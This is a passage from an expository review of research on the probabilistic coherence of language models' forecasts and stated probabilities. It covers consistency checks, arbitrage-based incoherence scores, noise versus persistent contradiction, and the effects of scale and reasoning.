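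GPT-4o combined these into sets of related questions. From "Will P happen?" and "Will Q happen?", it might write "Will both P and Q happen?", with detailed rules for deciding the answer. Random combinations can be absurd, such as a question about the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A language model therefore rated how relevant the questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the highest-rated combinations. A model also rejected sets that lacked the intended logical form. The forecasting model then received each question separately.

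To score the answers, Paleka and colleagues imagine a bookmaker who starts with the model's probabilities as prices and adjusts them as people bet. A bookmaker who never changed incoherent prices could lose without limit. If a trader moves the price of an event from F to p, the trader earns log p − log F if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − F) if it does not. The score V is the largest total gain that the trader can guarantee. For an event P and its negation, it is

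V = −2 log(√(F(P) × (1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) × F(not P))).

Probabilities of 50% and 60% for a statement and its negation give V ≈ 0.01, the level at which a check counts as failed. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but give a V of about 0.057. The higher score makes sense because a forecaster who says 1% when their other answer implies 11% has understated the chance by a factor of eleven.

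The researchers used a second score, which allows for random error. It compares each gap with the error expected from someone who estimated every probability by running an accurate simulation of the world 400 times.

The table lists each check and how often o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, failed it on the first score. F is the probability the model states.

| Check | Failed, website questions | Failed, news questions |
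|---|---|---|
| F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| F(P) = F(P reworded) | 56% | 53% |
| F(P) ≤ F(Q), where Q follows from P | 27% | 18% |
| F(P) + F(Q) = F(P and Q) + F(P or Q) | 65% | 57% |
| F(P and Q) is no more than F(P) or F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
| F(P or Q) is at least F(P) and F(Q), and no more than their sum | 48% | 48% |
| F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 60% | 63% |
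| F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 41% | 66% |
| F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P, Q and R) | 30% | 54% |
| F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × F(not Q) | 47% | 45% |

The failures were often large. On the website questions, o1-mini's average score for an event and its negation was 0.07, the score a model would get by giving each a probability of 63%. It failed almost as often when the second question only reworded the first, so negation may have added little difficulty. It passed tests based on inequalities more often than most tests based on equations, presumably because an inequality allows a range of answers.

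Some of the failures may be due to the questions. If GPT-4o's detailed rules for "not P" overlapped with its rules for P, or if some outcomes fit neither, the two probabilities need not add up to 100%. The researchers used a language model to filter out such cases, but it may have missed some.

### Consistency and forecasting accuracy

Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' inconsistency with their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Each forecaster was a model paired with a prompt, and up to 14 were tested on each set of questions. Less consistent forecasters were generally less accurate. The correlation was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions, or 0.85 and 0.66 with the inconsistency score that allows for random error.

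Stronger models may simply do better at everything. Error rates on a general test of academic knowledge also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency predicted the Brier score somewhat better, but the difference could be due to chance because there were so few forecasters and several were built on the same model.

The correlation also depended heavily on the check. For the check that F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q), the correlation was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the check on an event and its negation, it was 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that did better on this check were, if anything, less accurate.

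Part of the reason may be that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten, failing only the two that multiply conditional probabilities and the one that splits "P or Q" into P and "Q but not P". These three had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, from 0.63 to 0.75. The pattern is weaker on the website questions, where the check that splits "P or Q" had a correlation of only 0.20.

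Making a forecaster more consistent also won't necessarily make it more accurate, even if more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove some of the conflicts between them, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

### The largest guaranteed profit

A set of answers can pass many separate checks and still be incoherent as a whole. If a model gives each of three rival candidates a 50% chance of winning, any two of those probabilities are compatible, but the three add up to 150%. Andrews and Sarkar therefore test all the answers together.

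The researchers asked about share returns because the logical relations between such events are exact. They divided each return by the standard deviation of the share's last 60 daily returns and sorted the results into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "below −1 or at least 1", excluding the impossible and certain events. Each model received the last 60 returns without the company's name, and was told to act as a probabilistic forecaster. It then gave the probability of an event on the next trading day to four decimal places. The researchers asked each question in a new session, and repeated the process for 100 combinations of a share and a date between August and December 2025.

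Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if range j belongs to event i and 0 if it does not. A trader chooses stakes bᵢ whose sizes add up to at most 1, and the arbitrage profit is the most the trader can guarantee:

ℓ(p) = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)].

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. The same number also measures a distance. Let π be any probability distribution over the four ranges, and write (Mπ)ᵢ for the probability it gives to event i. Then

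ℓ(p) = min over π of [max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|].

A profit of 0.01 therefore means that moving each of the 14 probabilities by at most one percentage point could make them all coherent, and that no smaller limit would be enough. If a coherent forecast is within one point of every price, a trader who believed it would expect to gain at most 0.01 per unit staked, so no trader can guarantee more. The rest of the proof, that the trader can always guarantee this much, follows from the minimax theorem of game theory.

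In the example from the first section, the model gave two adjoining ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. A trader could buy a third of a ticket on each of the two ranges for a total of 0.2611, and sell the model a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever happens, leaving a profit of about 0.011. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the conflict.

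These probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60 to four decimal places, and the prompt listed 60 past returns. The model may have counted the days in each range and made a mistake, since 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. In that case, its method would have been coherent and the conflict would come from an arithmetic error. Consistent with this, the answers of GPT-OSS-120B, the model Andrews and Sarkar tested most, became more coherent when the prompt included the correct counts.

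### Differences between models and between questions

Andrews and Sarkar describe that example as particularly incoherent. The average profit for GPT-OSS-120B was only 0.0021, the same as if the model had given an event and its opposite a probability of 50.2% each. The profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six.

This was the lowest average among 15 models, which included Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.1994, which is equivalent to giving an event and its opposite a 70% probability each. All the models had the same instruction to act as a forecaster, so if opinions belong to roles, Mistral's answers were a poor performance of that role.

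The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157. Daily returns are hard to predict, so there was little room for one model to forecast better than another. The two rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, several models' training data extended past the test dates, which may have improved their Brier scores.

The theorem of Predd and colleagues helps explain how Mistral could be so incoherent without a much worse Brier score. If at least one of the 14 probabilities has to move by ε to make the set coherent, some coherent forecast lowers the total squared error by at least ε², whichever events occur. For Mistral, ε² is about 0.04, or 0.003 per event. Incoherence may add much more error than this minimum, but a large conflict among just a few events can have little effect on average accuracy.

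Questions that linked two shares or two days made the answers less coherent. Besides the 14 questions about each share, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for the probability of all 16 combinations of ranges for shares A and B. Adding these questions raised the average profit by 0.0024. Some increase was to be expected. Extra questions can never lower the guaranteed profit, because a trader can ignore any new bet that doesn't help.

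The researchers therefore also compared sets of eight questions, in which four asked how likely A's return was to fall in each range and four asked about combinations of A and B. In the linked sets, the four combinations placed A in one range and B in each of its four ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability for that range of A. In the other sets, the combinations were spread over different ranges of A, so this equation didn't apply. The profit was 0.0010 higher in the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test with two days. Errors of the same size can produce a larger profit when the answers have to satisfy one more equation, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model made larger errors on linked questions.

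Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years later, assuming the company was still listed. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, each more than three times the average for the next day. The distance in time may not be the reason, because the answers were no less coherent at ten years than at two, and the prompts for these questions were also longer, with extra conditions. The forecasts are already clearly incoherent, though nobody can measure their accuracy until August 2027 at the earliest.

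### One model, two readouts

Li and colleagues also put their questions to Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities, and compared it with both readouts of Qwen3.8-27B. Of their 160 texts, 100 were pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The other 60 were questions from medical research for which the evidence supports yes, supports no or is inconclusive.

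They asked ten questions about each item. For each of the three labels, they asked whether it was correct, whether it was incorrect, and whether one of the other two was correct. In the tenth question, they asked the model to choose among all three labels. The table shows the average size of each conflict, where X, Y and Z are the labels. The researchers collected Qwen's written probabilities only for the questions in the first row.

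| Rule | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X" and "not X" add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| "X" and "Y or Z" add up to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 | – |
| "X", "Y" and "Z" add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 | – |
| "Y or Z" equals "Y" plus "Z" | 0.138 | 0.158 | – |
| "Not X" equals "Y or Z" | 0.060 | 0.106 | – |
| "X" has the same probability in a yes-no question and in a choice | 0.091 | 0.131 | – |

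Random variation between repeated calls could account for only about 0.013 of Jev's 0.064. Li and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for the gap between Jev and Qwen's first-token probabilities. The gap was just as large on pairs where the two systems gave "X" similar probabilities, so it wasn't caused by one system answering closer to 0 or 1, which leaves less room for small conflicts. Removing double negatives such as "not contradiction", which might have confused Qwen, raised its average conflict to 0.385.

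Exactly one of the three labels is correct for each item, so coherent probabilities must average 1/3 for the statements about single labels and 2/3 for their negations. Qwen's first-token probabilities averaged 0.24 and 0.50, both too low. For example, it gave "the label is entailment" an average of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42. Its written probabilities averaged 0.34 and 0.71, which is slightly too high, mainly for negations.

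Some of these low first-token probabilities may not be mistakes. If a model treats all three labels as about equally likely, "no" is the best answer to each question about a single label, so its probabilities of "yes" can add up to much less than 1. This might partly explain why Qwen's three first-token probabilities added up to 0.71 on average. But the same model should answer "yes" when asked whether the label is not X, and Qwen often didn't.

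The figure of 0.293 therefore depends on the readout as well as on Qwen. Each readout still produced conflicts, so choosing the better one would reduce the problem but not remove it. A study that compares several models using only first-token probabilities may partly be measuring how well that readout suits each model.

The conflicts in Qwen's first-token probabilities were larger but more regular than those in its written answers. Nearly all of them went in the same direction, as they would if models reported degrees of belief with a regular distortion. But their size ranged from about 0.10 for "contradiction" to 0.48 for "entailment", so subtracting a single number from every answer would not correct them.

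Jev's errors partly resemble those of the Bayesian Sampler, though this may be a coincidence. With five imagined cases and β = 1, the theory would turn an average of 1/3 into 0.381 and one of 2/3 into 0.619. Jev averaged 0.380 for single labels and 0.624 for "Y or Z", but 0.674 for the equivalent "not X". The theory also predicts that average answers to a question will stay between 0.14 and 0.86, but Jev sometimes returned 0.01 or 0.99, and its repeated answers hardly varied.

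### What the sizes mean in practice

Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage profit puts these results on one scale. For an event and its negation, it is half the amount by which the sum of the two probabilities differs from 1. Jev's average is 0.032, and Qwen's is 0.147 with first-token probabilities and 0.061 with written ones. These figures fall between GPT-OSS-120B's 0.002 and Mistral's 0.199, although the tasks were very different. If anyone had honoured the bets, a trader who staked $1,000 could have guaranteed a profit of about $2 on average against GPT-OSS-120B and $199 against Mistral.

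For most decisions, an error of 0.2 percentage points doesn't matter and one of 20 points does. Whether an error between those sizes matters depends on how close the probability is to the point where the user would act differently. Suppose a program accepts a label if its probability is above 50%. The program could prompt the model to judge either whether the label is correct or whether it is incorrect. In Li and colleagues' data, the two prompts would lead to different decisions in 7% of cases with Jev, 12% with Qwen's written probabilities and 42% with its first-token probabilities.

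Jev's conflicts were largest when it was uncertain. They averaged 0.142 when its probability for a label was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Sending the uncertain cases to a person would therefore avoid most of the conflict. This would work less well with Qwen's first-token probabilities, whose conflicts averaged 0.296 when Qwen was uncertain and 0.272 when it was confident.

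Rounding can make coherent probabilities incoherent. The probabilities of three equally likely outcomes add up to 99% when rounded to whole percentages, and to 90% when rounded to the nearest ten points. But rounding moves each number by at most half a step, so it can't create an arbitrage profit of more than half a step. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimals, which limits the effect to 0.00005, about a fortieth of GPT-OSS-120B's average. Even if a model ignored that request and rounded to the nearest ten points, rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.05, far below Mistral's average. Jev reports two decimals, so rounding could account for at most 0.01 of the average gap of 0.064 between its answers about "X" and "not X". Using Qwen's unrounded first-token probabilities changed its average only from 0.293 to 0.292.

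### How the choice of questions affects the score

A model can look coherent or incoherent depending on which questions a researcher asks. Jev does fairly well on a label and its negation, but its probabilities for the three labels add up to 1.14 on average. It overstates each label by about 0.047, an error that counts once when a researcher compares "X" with "not X" and three times when the researcher adds up all the labels. Similarly, in the study by Imannezhad and colleagues, GPT-5 was almost perfectly coherent on opposites but not on combinations of events.

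A model's good score on one set of questions is weak evidence that it will score well on another. Even the ranking of models may change between sets, particularly if one contains only opposites and the other contains conditional probabilities.

All of these studies also report averages, and none searched for the questions where a model's probabilities conflict most. Fluri and colleagues did this kind of search in chess, using a program that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela's ratings conflict as much as possible. It found up to nine times as many failures as picking positions at random. A similar search would probably find larger conflicts in language models' probabilities, even for a model like GPT-OSS-120B, whose average conflict is close to zero.

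## Whether the inconsistency is noise, and whether stronger models have less of it

A model's answers can conflict because each contains some random error, or because the model would contradict itself even if asked many times. For example, if its estimates of two rival candidates' chances of winning each scatter around 50%, the averages could be its degrees of belief with the noise removed. If the averages are 60% each, they add up to more than 100%, and averaging more answers would only measure that contradiction more precisely.

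Coherent averages don't prove that the answers reflect a belief. A program that picks a random number between 0 and 1 for every question will average 50% for each event and 50% for its negation, so its averages are coherent. Conflicts that remain after averaging are more informative, because they rule out the simplest version of the view that models have degrees of belief, in which the beliefs are coherent and the answers differ from them only by random error.

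### A test that separates noise from contradiction

Potash compares a model's direct answer to a question with the answer that follows from its replies to simpler questions. In one of his test cases, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt gives each source's track record but doesn't say whether one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. That unstated fact is the hidden variable, z, and the closure of the plant is the event X. The test has four steps:

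1. Ask for P(X) directly. The correct answer is 0.307.
2. Ask how likely each value of the hidden variable is. The correct answers are 0.258 for "careful" and 0.742 for "careless".
3. Ask how likely X is given each value. The correct answers are 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless.
4. Combine the answers from steps 2 and 3 by the law of total probability: D = Σ P(z) × P(X given z) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

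Each question goes into a separate conversation, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. A coherent model's direct answer would equal D even if all its numbers were wrong.

Potash measures the gap between the two in log-odds and calls it the residual:

r = log[P(X) ÷ (1 − P(X))] − log[D ÷ (1 − D)].

If a model answered 0.35 directly and its other answers implied 0.307, the residual would be about 0.20 in log-odds. Doubling a probability from 1% to 2% changes the log-odds about as much as raising it from a third to a half. When both estimates are close to one half, a residual of 0.1 is a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so Potash treats answers below 0.01 as 0.01 and answers above 0.99 as 0.99.

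He then repeats 83 of these comparisons in three wordings. For comparison i and wording k, the residual is rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ, where μᵢ is the persistent part and eᵢₖ the noise. Let r̄ᵢ be the average of the three residuals. Then:

- (rewording noise)² = the average, over all comparisons, of the variance of rᵢ₁, rᵢ₂ and rᵢ₃
- (persistent incoherence)² = the average of r̄ᵢ² − (rewording noise)² ÷ 3

The subtraction is necessary because an average of three noisy numbers still contains a third of the noise variance. Suppose one comparison has residuals of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and another has 0.2, 0 and −0.2. Both have a variance of 0.04, so the rewording noise is the square root of that, 0.20. The averages are 0.3 and 0, and the mean of their squares is 0.045. Subtracting a third of 0.04, about 0.013, leaves 0.032. The persistent incoherence is the square root of 0.032, about 0.18, and all of it comes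 from the first comparison.

### Results for seven models

In the table, the mean residual is the average size of the gap over 90 test cases in a single wording. The last two columns come from the 83 repeated comparisons. Square brackets show 95% intervals.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 [0.06, 0.11] | 0.16 | 0.08 [0.02, 0.13] |
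| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 [0.07, 0.17] | 0.34 | 0.00 [0.00, 0.14] |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 [0.10, 0.21] | 0.30 | 0.27 [0.10, 0.40] |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 [0.15, 0.27] | 0.51 | 0.21 [0.00, 0.32] |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 [0.19, 0.34] | 0.50 | 0.28 [0.10, 0.40] |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 [0.20, 0.33] | 0.53 | 0.11 [0.00, 0.25] |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 [0.27, 0.49] | 0.64 | 0.35 [0.15, 0.48] |

GLM and Gemini look equally incoherent in a single wording, but their estimated persistent incoherence is 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. If these estimates are right and further wordings behave like the first three, averaging ten wordings would reduce GLM's root-mean-square gap from about 0.54 to 0.20, and Gemini's from about 0.57 to 0.32. The root mean square gives large gaps more weight than the mean residual does. Potash concludes that GLM's answers are mostly unstable, while Gemini's judgments are inconsistent.

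The data only weakly support that contrast. The two intervals overlap between 0.10 and 0.25, so both models could have a persistent incoherence of 0.2. Potash also treated the 83 comparisons as independent, but they come from 57 test cases and some share a direct answer, so the intervals may be slightly too narrow.

The evidence of persistent incoherence is clearest for Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek. GPT's interval also excludes zero, but GPT is not necessarily less coherent than Opus, whose interval extends slightly higher. GPT's answers vary less with wording, which makes a small contradiction easier to detect. DeepSeek is almost exactly coherent in most cases, with a median residual of 0.013, but has large residuals in a few.

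"Persistent" here means that an effect appears across three opening phrases that are close to synonyms. In every step 3 question, Potash asked the model to suppose that it had learned the hidden fact "from a completely reliable check". If a model reacts oddly to that phrase, the effect will appear in all three wordings and count as persistent. He also asked each wording only once, so his measure of rewording noise includes random variation that would occur with an identical prompt. His paper is a single-author preprint, and the finer comparisons between models need replication.

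### Whether a simple correction would work

Potash's results suggest that, for most of the models, subtracting a fixed amount from every direct answer would not remove most of the incoherence in their reported degrees of belief. A bias shared by all of a model's direct answers accounts for at most a sixth of the squared persistent incoherence in most of the models, and the rest varies from case to case. The bias also differs between models. Haiku's direct answers were higher than the sums from its other answers by 0.14 on average, and Gemini's were lower by 0.11.

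The Bayesian Sampler, the theory that people count a few imagined cases and then hedge, doesn't explain much of this either. With eight cases and β = 1, hedging raises the direct answer in the textile example from 0.307 to 0.346. But it also changes the other answers, which then combine to 0.335, so the residual is only 0.045.

The type of question matters much more. When the prompt states every probability and the case is a single calculation, no model's mean residual exceeds 0.055. The largest mean residuals, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, come from claims made up of several linked parts, where the prompt describes the sources in words such as "almost always correct". Words alone are not the main difficulty, since the same two models have residuals of 0.075 and 0.110 on simpler cases about faulty machines that are also described in words.

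Direct answers with large residuals also tend to be less accurate. In each model with more than a handful of large residuals, the direct answer's error was two to five times as large when the residual exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. Some link is unavoidable, because when two estimates of the same probability differ, at least one must be wrong. In inconsistent cases, the sum over the hidden variable was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, while the direct answer was usually closer for Haiku and DeepSeek. We therefore can't assume that either estimate is the model's real opinion and the other a distortion of it.

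### Random variation and rewording

An earlier design can separate random variation from the effect of wording. In *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) asked five open models practical questions with numerical answers, such as how many trucks someone needs to move a given number of boxes. They made 50 versions of each question by translating it through other languages and back into English, used three different quantities, and collected 50 replies to each version. They could then divide the variance of the answers into parts due to the quantity, the wording, and random variation between replies to the same prompt.

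The last part was the largest in all five models, partly because the questions left room for different assumptions, for example about traffic, and the models answered in free text at a temperature of 1. Larger models responded more to the quantity, but also slightly more to the wording. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, wording caused only about 0.4% of the variance on the truck question. But the model also hardly changed its answer when the number of boxes changed, so its steadiness was not a sign of understanding.

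Andrews and Sarkar measured the effect of random variation on coherence more directly. They asked GPT-OSS-120B each of their questions about share returns five times and averaged the answers before calculating the arbitrage profit, the largest gain a trader could guarantee. The profit from the averaged answers can't exceed the average of the profits from the separate sets. For example, if one set of answers gives the only two candidates in an election 60% each and another gives them 40% each, both sets are incoherent, but their average of 50% each is coherent.

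Even so, averaging reduced the incoherence only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical across all five runs and there was little random variation to remove. All five runs used the same prompt, so this result doesn't measure how much of the incoherence is noise from rewording. A model can give the same answer each time it sees one wording and still change its answer when the question is reworded.

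### Irrelevant notes and extra information

Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes from the user to the prompt without changing the questions. Most of the seven notes made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent. In some, the user said that their phone battery was at 70%, that they had invested about 10% of their savings in the company, or that they were scared about what the share might do. The notes with the largest effects were one in which the user felt "really optimistic about this" and one in which they knew little about forecasting but their "gut" put the probability at around 70%. The worst notes increased the arbitrage profit about tenfold.

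A small bias towards one number can produce an effect of that size. If a model starts with coherent probabilities for the four ranges of return, and a note moves each answer one-twentieth of the way towards 70%, the four probabilities add up to 109%. A trader who bets equally against all four ranges can then guarantee a profit of about 0.02 per unit staked, roughly ten times the model's usual average. Averaging over runs would not remove the bias, because every run would contain it.

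The note about the battery is a more convincing example than the note about the user's gut feeling, because a battery level gives no reason to change a forecast. The user's 70% refers to whichever event the question is about, so in one conversation the user gives a 70% chance to a return in a certain range, and in another gives the same chance to a return outside it. A forecaster who gave the user's opinion a little weight would raise both probabilities without making a mistake, since each answer would use different information.

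Relevant information sometimes made the model's answers less coherent. Naming the company had a slight effect, and adding a real news headline about it had a much larger one. The model might have judged the headline's effect separately in each conversation, without making the changes fit together. Its answers also became much less coherent when it was told to count how many past returns fell in each range, use the proportions as starting estimates, and then apply its own judgment. If the model had stopped at the proportions, its answers would have been coherent, so the incoherence probably came from counting errors or from adjusting each estimate separately.

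Other effects are harder to explain. Including two shares' returns in the prompt made the answers less coherent, even on questions about only one of the shares. Forecasts for the next day were more coherent when the introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two. That difference is hard to attribute to a change of character, so it best fits the view that wording shapes the answers. But the changes are small in absolute terms because GPT-OSS-120B was already so coherent, and this experiment doesn't show how other models would react.

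### Asking the questions together

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a share into one prompt, the incoherence nearly disappeared, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but asking about two events with no such simple relation made the answers less coherent than asking about each alone. So the benefit comes from seeing questions whose answers must fit together, rather than from answering several questions at once.

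GPT-OSS-120B can therefore follow the rules of probability on these questions when it sees which rules apply. Its failure to do so in separate conversations has at least two possible explanations. It may have a single forecast for the share and report it inaccurately each time, or it may have no existing forecast and work out a new one for each question. In either case, a prompt with all 14 questions lets the model choose four probabilities, one for each range, and add them up to answer the rest.

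These explanations make different predictions about the four probabilities. If the answers come from a single forecast, the joint prompt should give nearly the same probabilities as the average of many separate prompts. If the model makes up a forecast on the spot, the joint answers could be coherent but quite different from that average, and could change when the 14 questions appear in another order. The amount of incoherence alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

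### Larger and more capable models

Whether stronger models are more consistent seems to depend on what researchers test and how they score it. In Potash's test, the flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic were the most coherent, and Anthropic's small model, Haiku, was the least. Andrews cites earlier work in which later generations of models depart less from rational choice. But in the 15-model comparison by Andrews and Sarkar, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, was more coherent than the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

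The clearest link with size comes from Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* They tested base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. Their method takes two candidates, such as Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and a piece of evidence, such as "I prefer reading social observers". They read off the probability that the model continues "My favourite author is" with each name, before and after the evidence. They also read off how probable the evidence is after each name. Write c₁ and c₂ for the candidates and x for the evidence. Bayes' theorem requires these two quantities to be equal:

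- expected change = log[P(x given c₁) ÷ P(x given c₂)]
- observed change = log[P(c₁ given x) ÷ P(c₂ given x)] − log[P(c₁) ÷ P(c₂)]

Imran and colleagues calculated the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which is the correlation between the expected and observed changes, over 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and context. It rose from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models they tested. Across all the models they tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

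A model can have a high coefficient even if its changes are the wrong size. One that always changed its log-odds by a tenth of the required amount would have a perfect coefficient of 1. All the models changed their log-odds too little. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the observed change was typically about 48% of the expected one, so evidence that should have made Austen ten times as likely relative to Shakespeare made her about three times as likely. Some of this shortfall may be a statistical effect, because noise in the expected changes flattens the line that relates them to the observed changes.

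Imran and colleagues considered measuring the error directly but found that this rewards a model for having no information. If a model gave every token the same probability, its odds would never change and its probabilities would never imply that they should, so its error would be zero. They suggest that such a measure may be why Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

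It is also uncertain whether these quantities have to agree in a base model, because the two sides of the comparison put the sentences in different orders. A text predictor can properly give "I prefer social observers. My favourite author is Jane Austen" a different probability from the same sentences reversed. The theorem applies only if the sentences express the same facts in either order. Applying the test to assistants would require probabilities of propositions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) takes a step toward this by calculating the coefficient both from probabilities that models write down and from their internal states.

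### One rule mastered and another broken

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested newer assistants on their written probabilities. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked in separate prompts how likely success was and how likely failure was. Each model answered five to ten times. Their score is

P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

and they call a positive score optimistic. Fourteen of 16 models had positive scores, including GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

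The score's name is misleading, because its formula is equivalent to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which measures only how far the sum of the two answers is above or below 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1 and counted as optimistic, but its estimates of success averaged almost exactly 50% and its estimates of failure about 56%, so if anything it overstated the chance of failure. The scores are still useful as a test of coherence, and averaging over runs did not remove the inconsistency.

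Size had a mixed effect. GPT-5.4 scored lower than its smaller version, but Mistral Large scored higher than Mistral Small, and Sonnet was further from zero than Haiku. Training after the text-prediction stage had a bigger effect, but it didn't always help. It took Qwen3-14B from +16.1 to −0.1, which is almost perfect, but took Qwen3-4B from +0.4 to −15.5. It raised the score in all four Llama pairs.

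Cho and Koshiyama also tested five models on the conjunction rule and on monotonicity. Monotonicity requires the probability to keep moving in one direction as a scenario adds evidence pointing that way.

| Model | Conjunction errors | Reversals in the monotonicity test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
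| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

The model with the most conjunction errors had the fewest reversals. Across ten languages, the three models with full results reversed direction in 26 to 47% of cases. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training more easily corrects errors a model can avoid in one step than errors it can avoid only by weighing a sequence of evidence consistently.

Noise is another possible explanation. Small errors are unlikely to violate the conjunction rule if "A and B" is much less likely than A, but they can easily reverse neighbouring steps in a sequence of evidence, which may call for nearly the same probability. If each step should raise the answer by 2 points, and answers scatter around their proper values with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 32% of neighbouring pairs would go the wrong way by chance. A rate of reversals doesn't distinguish between many small slips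 and a few serious mistakes. Monotonicity is also not an axiom of probability, and holds only if each new piece of evidence supports the outcome given the earlier evidence.

Results for GPT-OSS-120B suggest that incoherence depends heavily on the questions. In the study of share returns, the model's average incoherence was equivalent to giving an event and its opposite probabilities that total 100.4%. On Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios, its answers for success and failure totaled 106.3% on average. The share prompts included 60 past returns the model could use to calculate an estimate, while the scenarios gave only a description. When Cho and Koshiyama stated a probability in the scenario, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, the conflict disappeared in every model.

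### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning clearly helps with some kinds of consistency. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models' choices satisfy four axioms that together allow us to describe someone as maximising expected utility. Models that reasoned first complied more often in every family they tested. These are the axioms, with the way the researchers tested each:

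- **Completeness**: the model can compare any two options. The test asks for the same choice twice with the options in opposite orders, and a model fails if its choice changes.
- **Transitivity**: a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity**: as the chance of the better prize in a gamble rises from 0 to 100%, the model switches from a sure payment to the gamble exactly once.
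- **Independence**: mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't reverse the model's preference between them.

These tests differ from the others in this section because the prompt gives the probabilities and the model only has to use them. In the tests of continuity and independence, the prompt also instructs the model to maximise its money. The model can then calculate that a 60% chance of $30 and a 40% chance of $10 are worth $22 on average, which is better than a sure $20. Reasoning gives it room to do that arithmetic. Without reasoning, several models' choices hardly depended on the difference in value between the options, and one version of Olmo 3 mostly chose by the order of the options when the odds of one gamble were unknown.

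The written reasoning doesn't always determine the answer, though. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned that it could not receive money and should reply "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests how coherent the preferences of GPT-5.4 models remain when the details of a choice vary. It compares the models with reasoning on and off at five matched levels of capacity. Reasoning clearly raised coherence in the Nano, Mini and standard models, with the largest gain, 32.9 percentage points, in Nano. The gains varied by topic. Mini's coherence rose from 58 to 86% on global politics but only from 29 to 36% on personal freedom. With reasoning on, Mini scored 74.3% and the larger standard model scored 58.6%, so neither size nor reasoning alone explains the results.

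Potash found that longer reasoning had no benefit for coherence. The two most coherent models in his test used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer. DeepSeek used about 16,900 and came third, while Grok used 7,200 and was less coherent than DeepSeek. These models differ in many other ways, so he also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. The correlations between reasoning length and coherence were between −0.08 and 0.13, and none differed reliably from zero.

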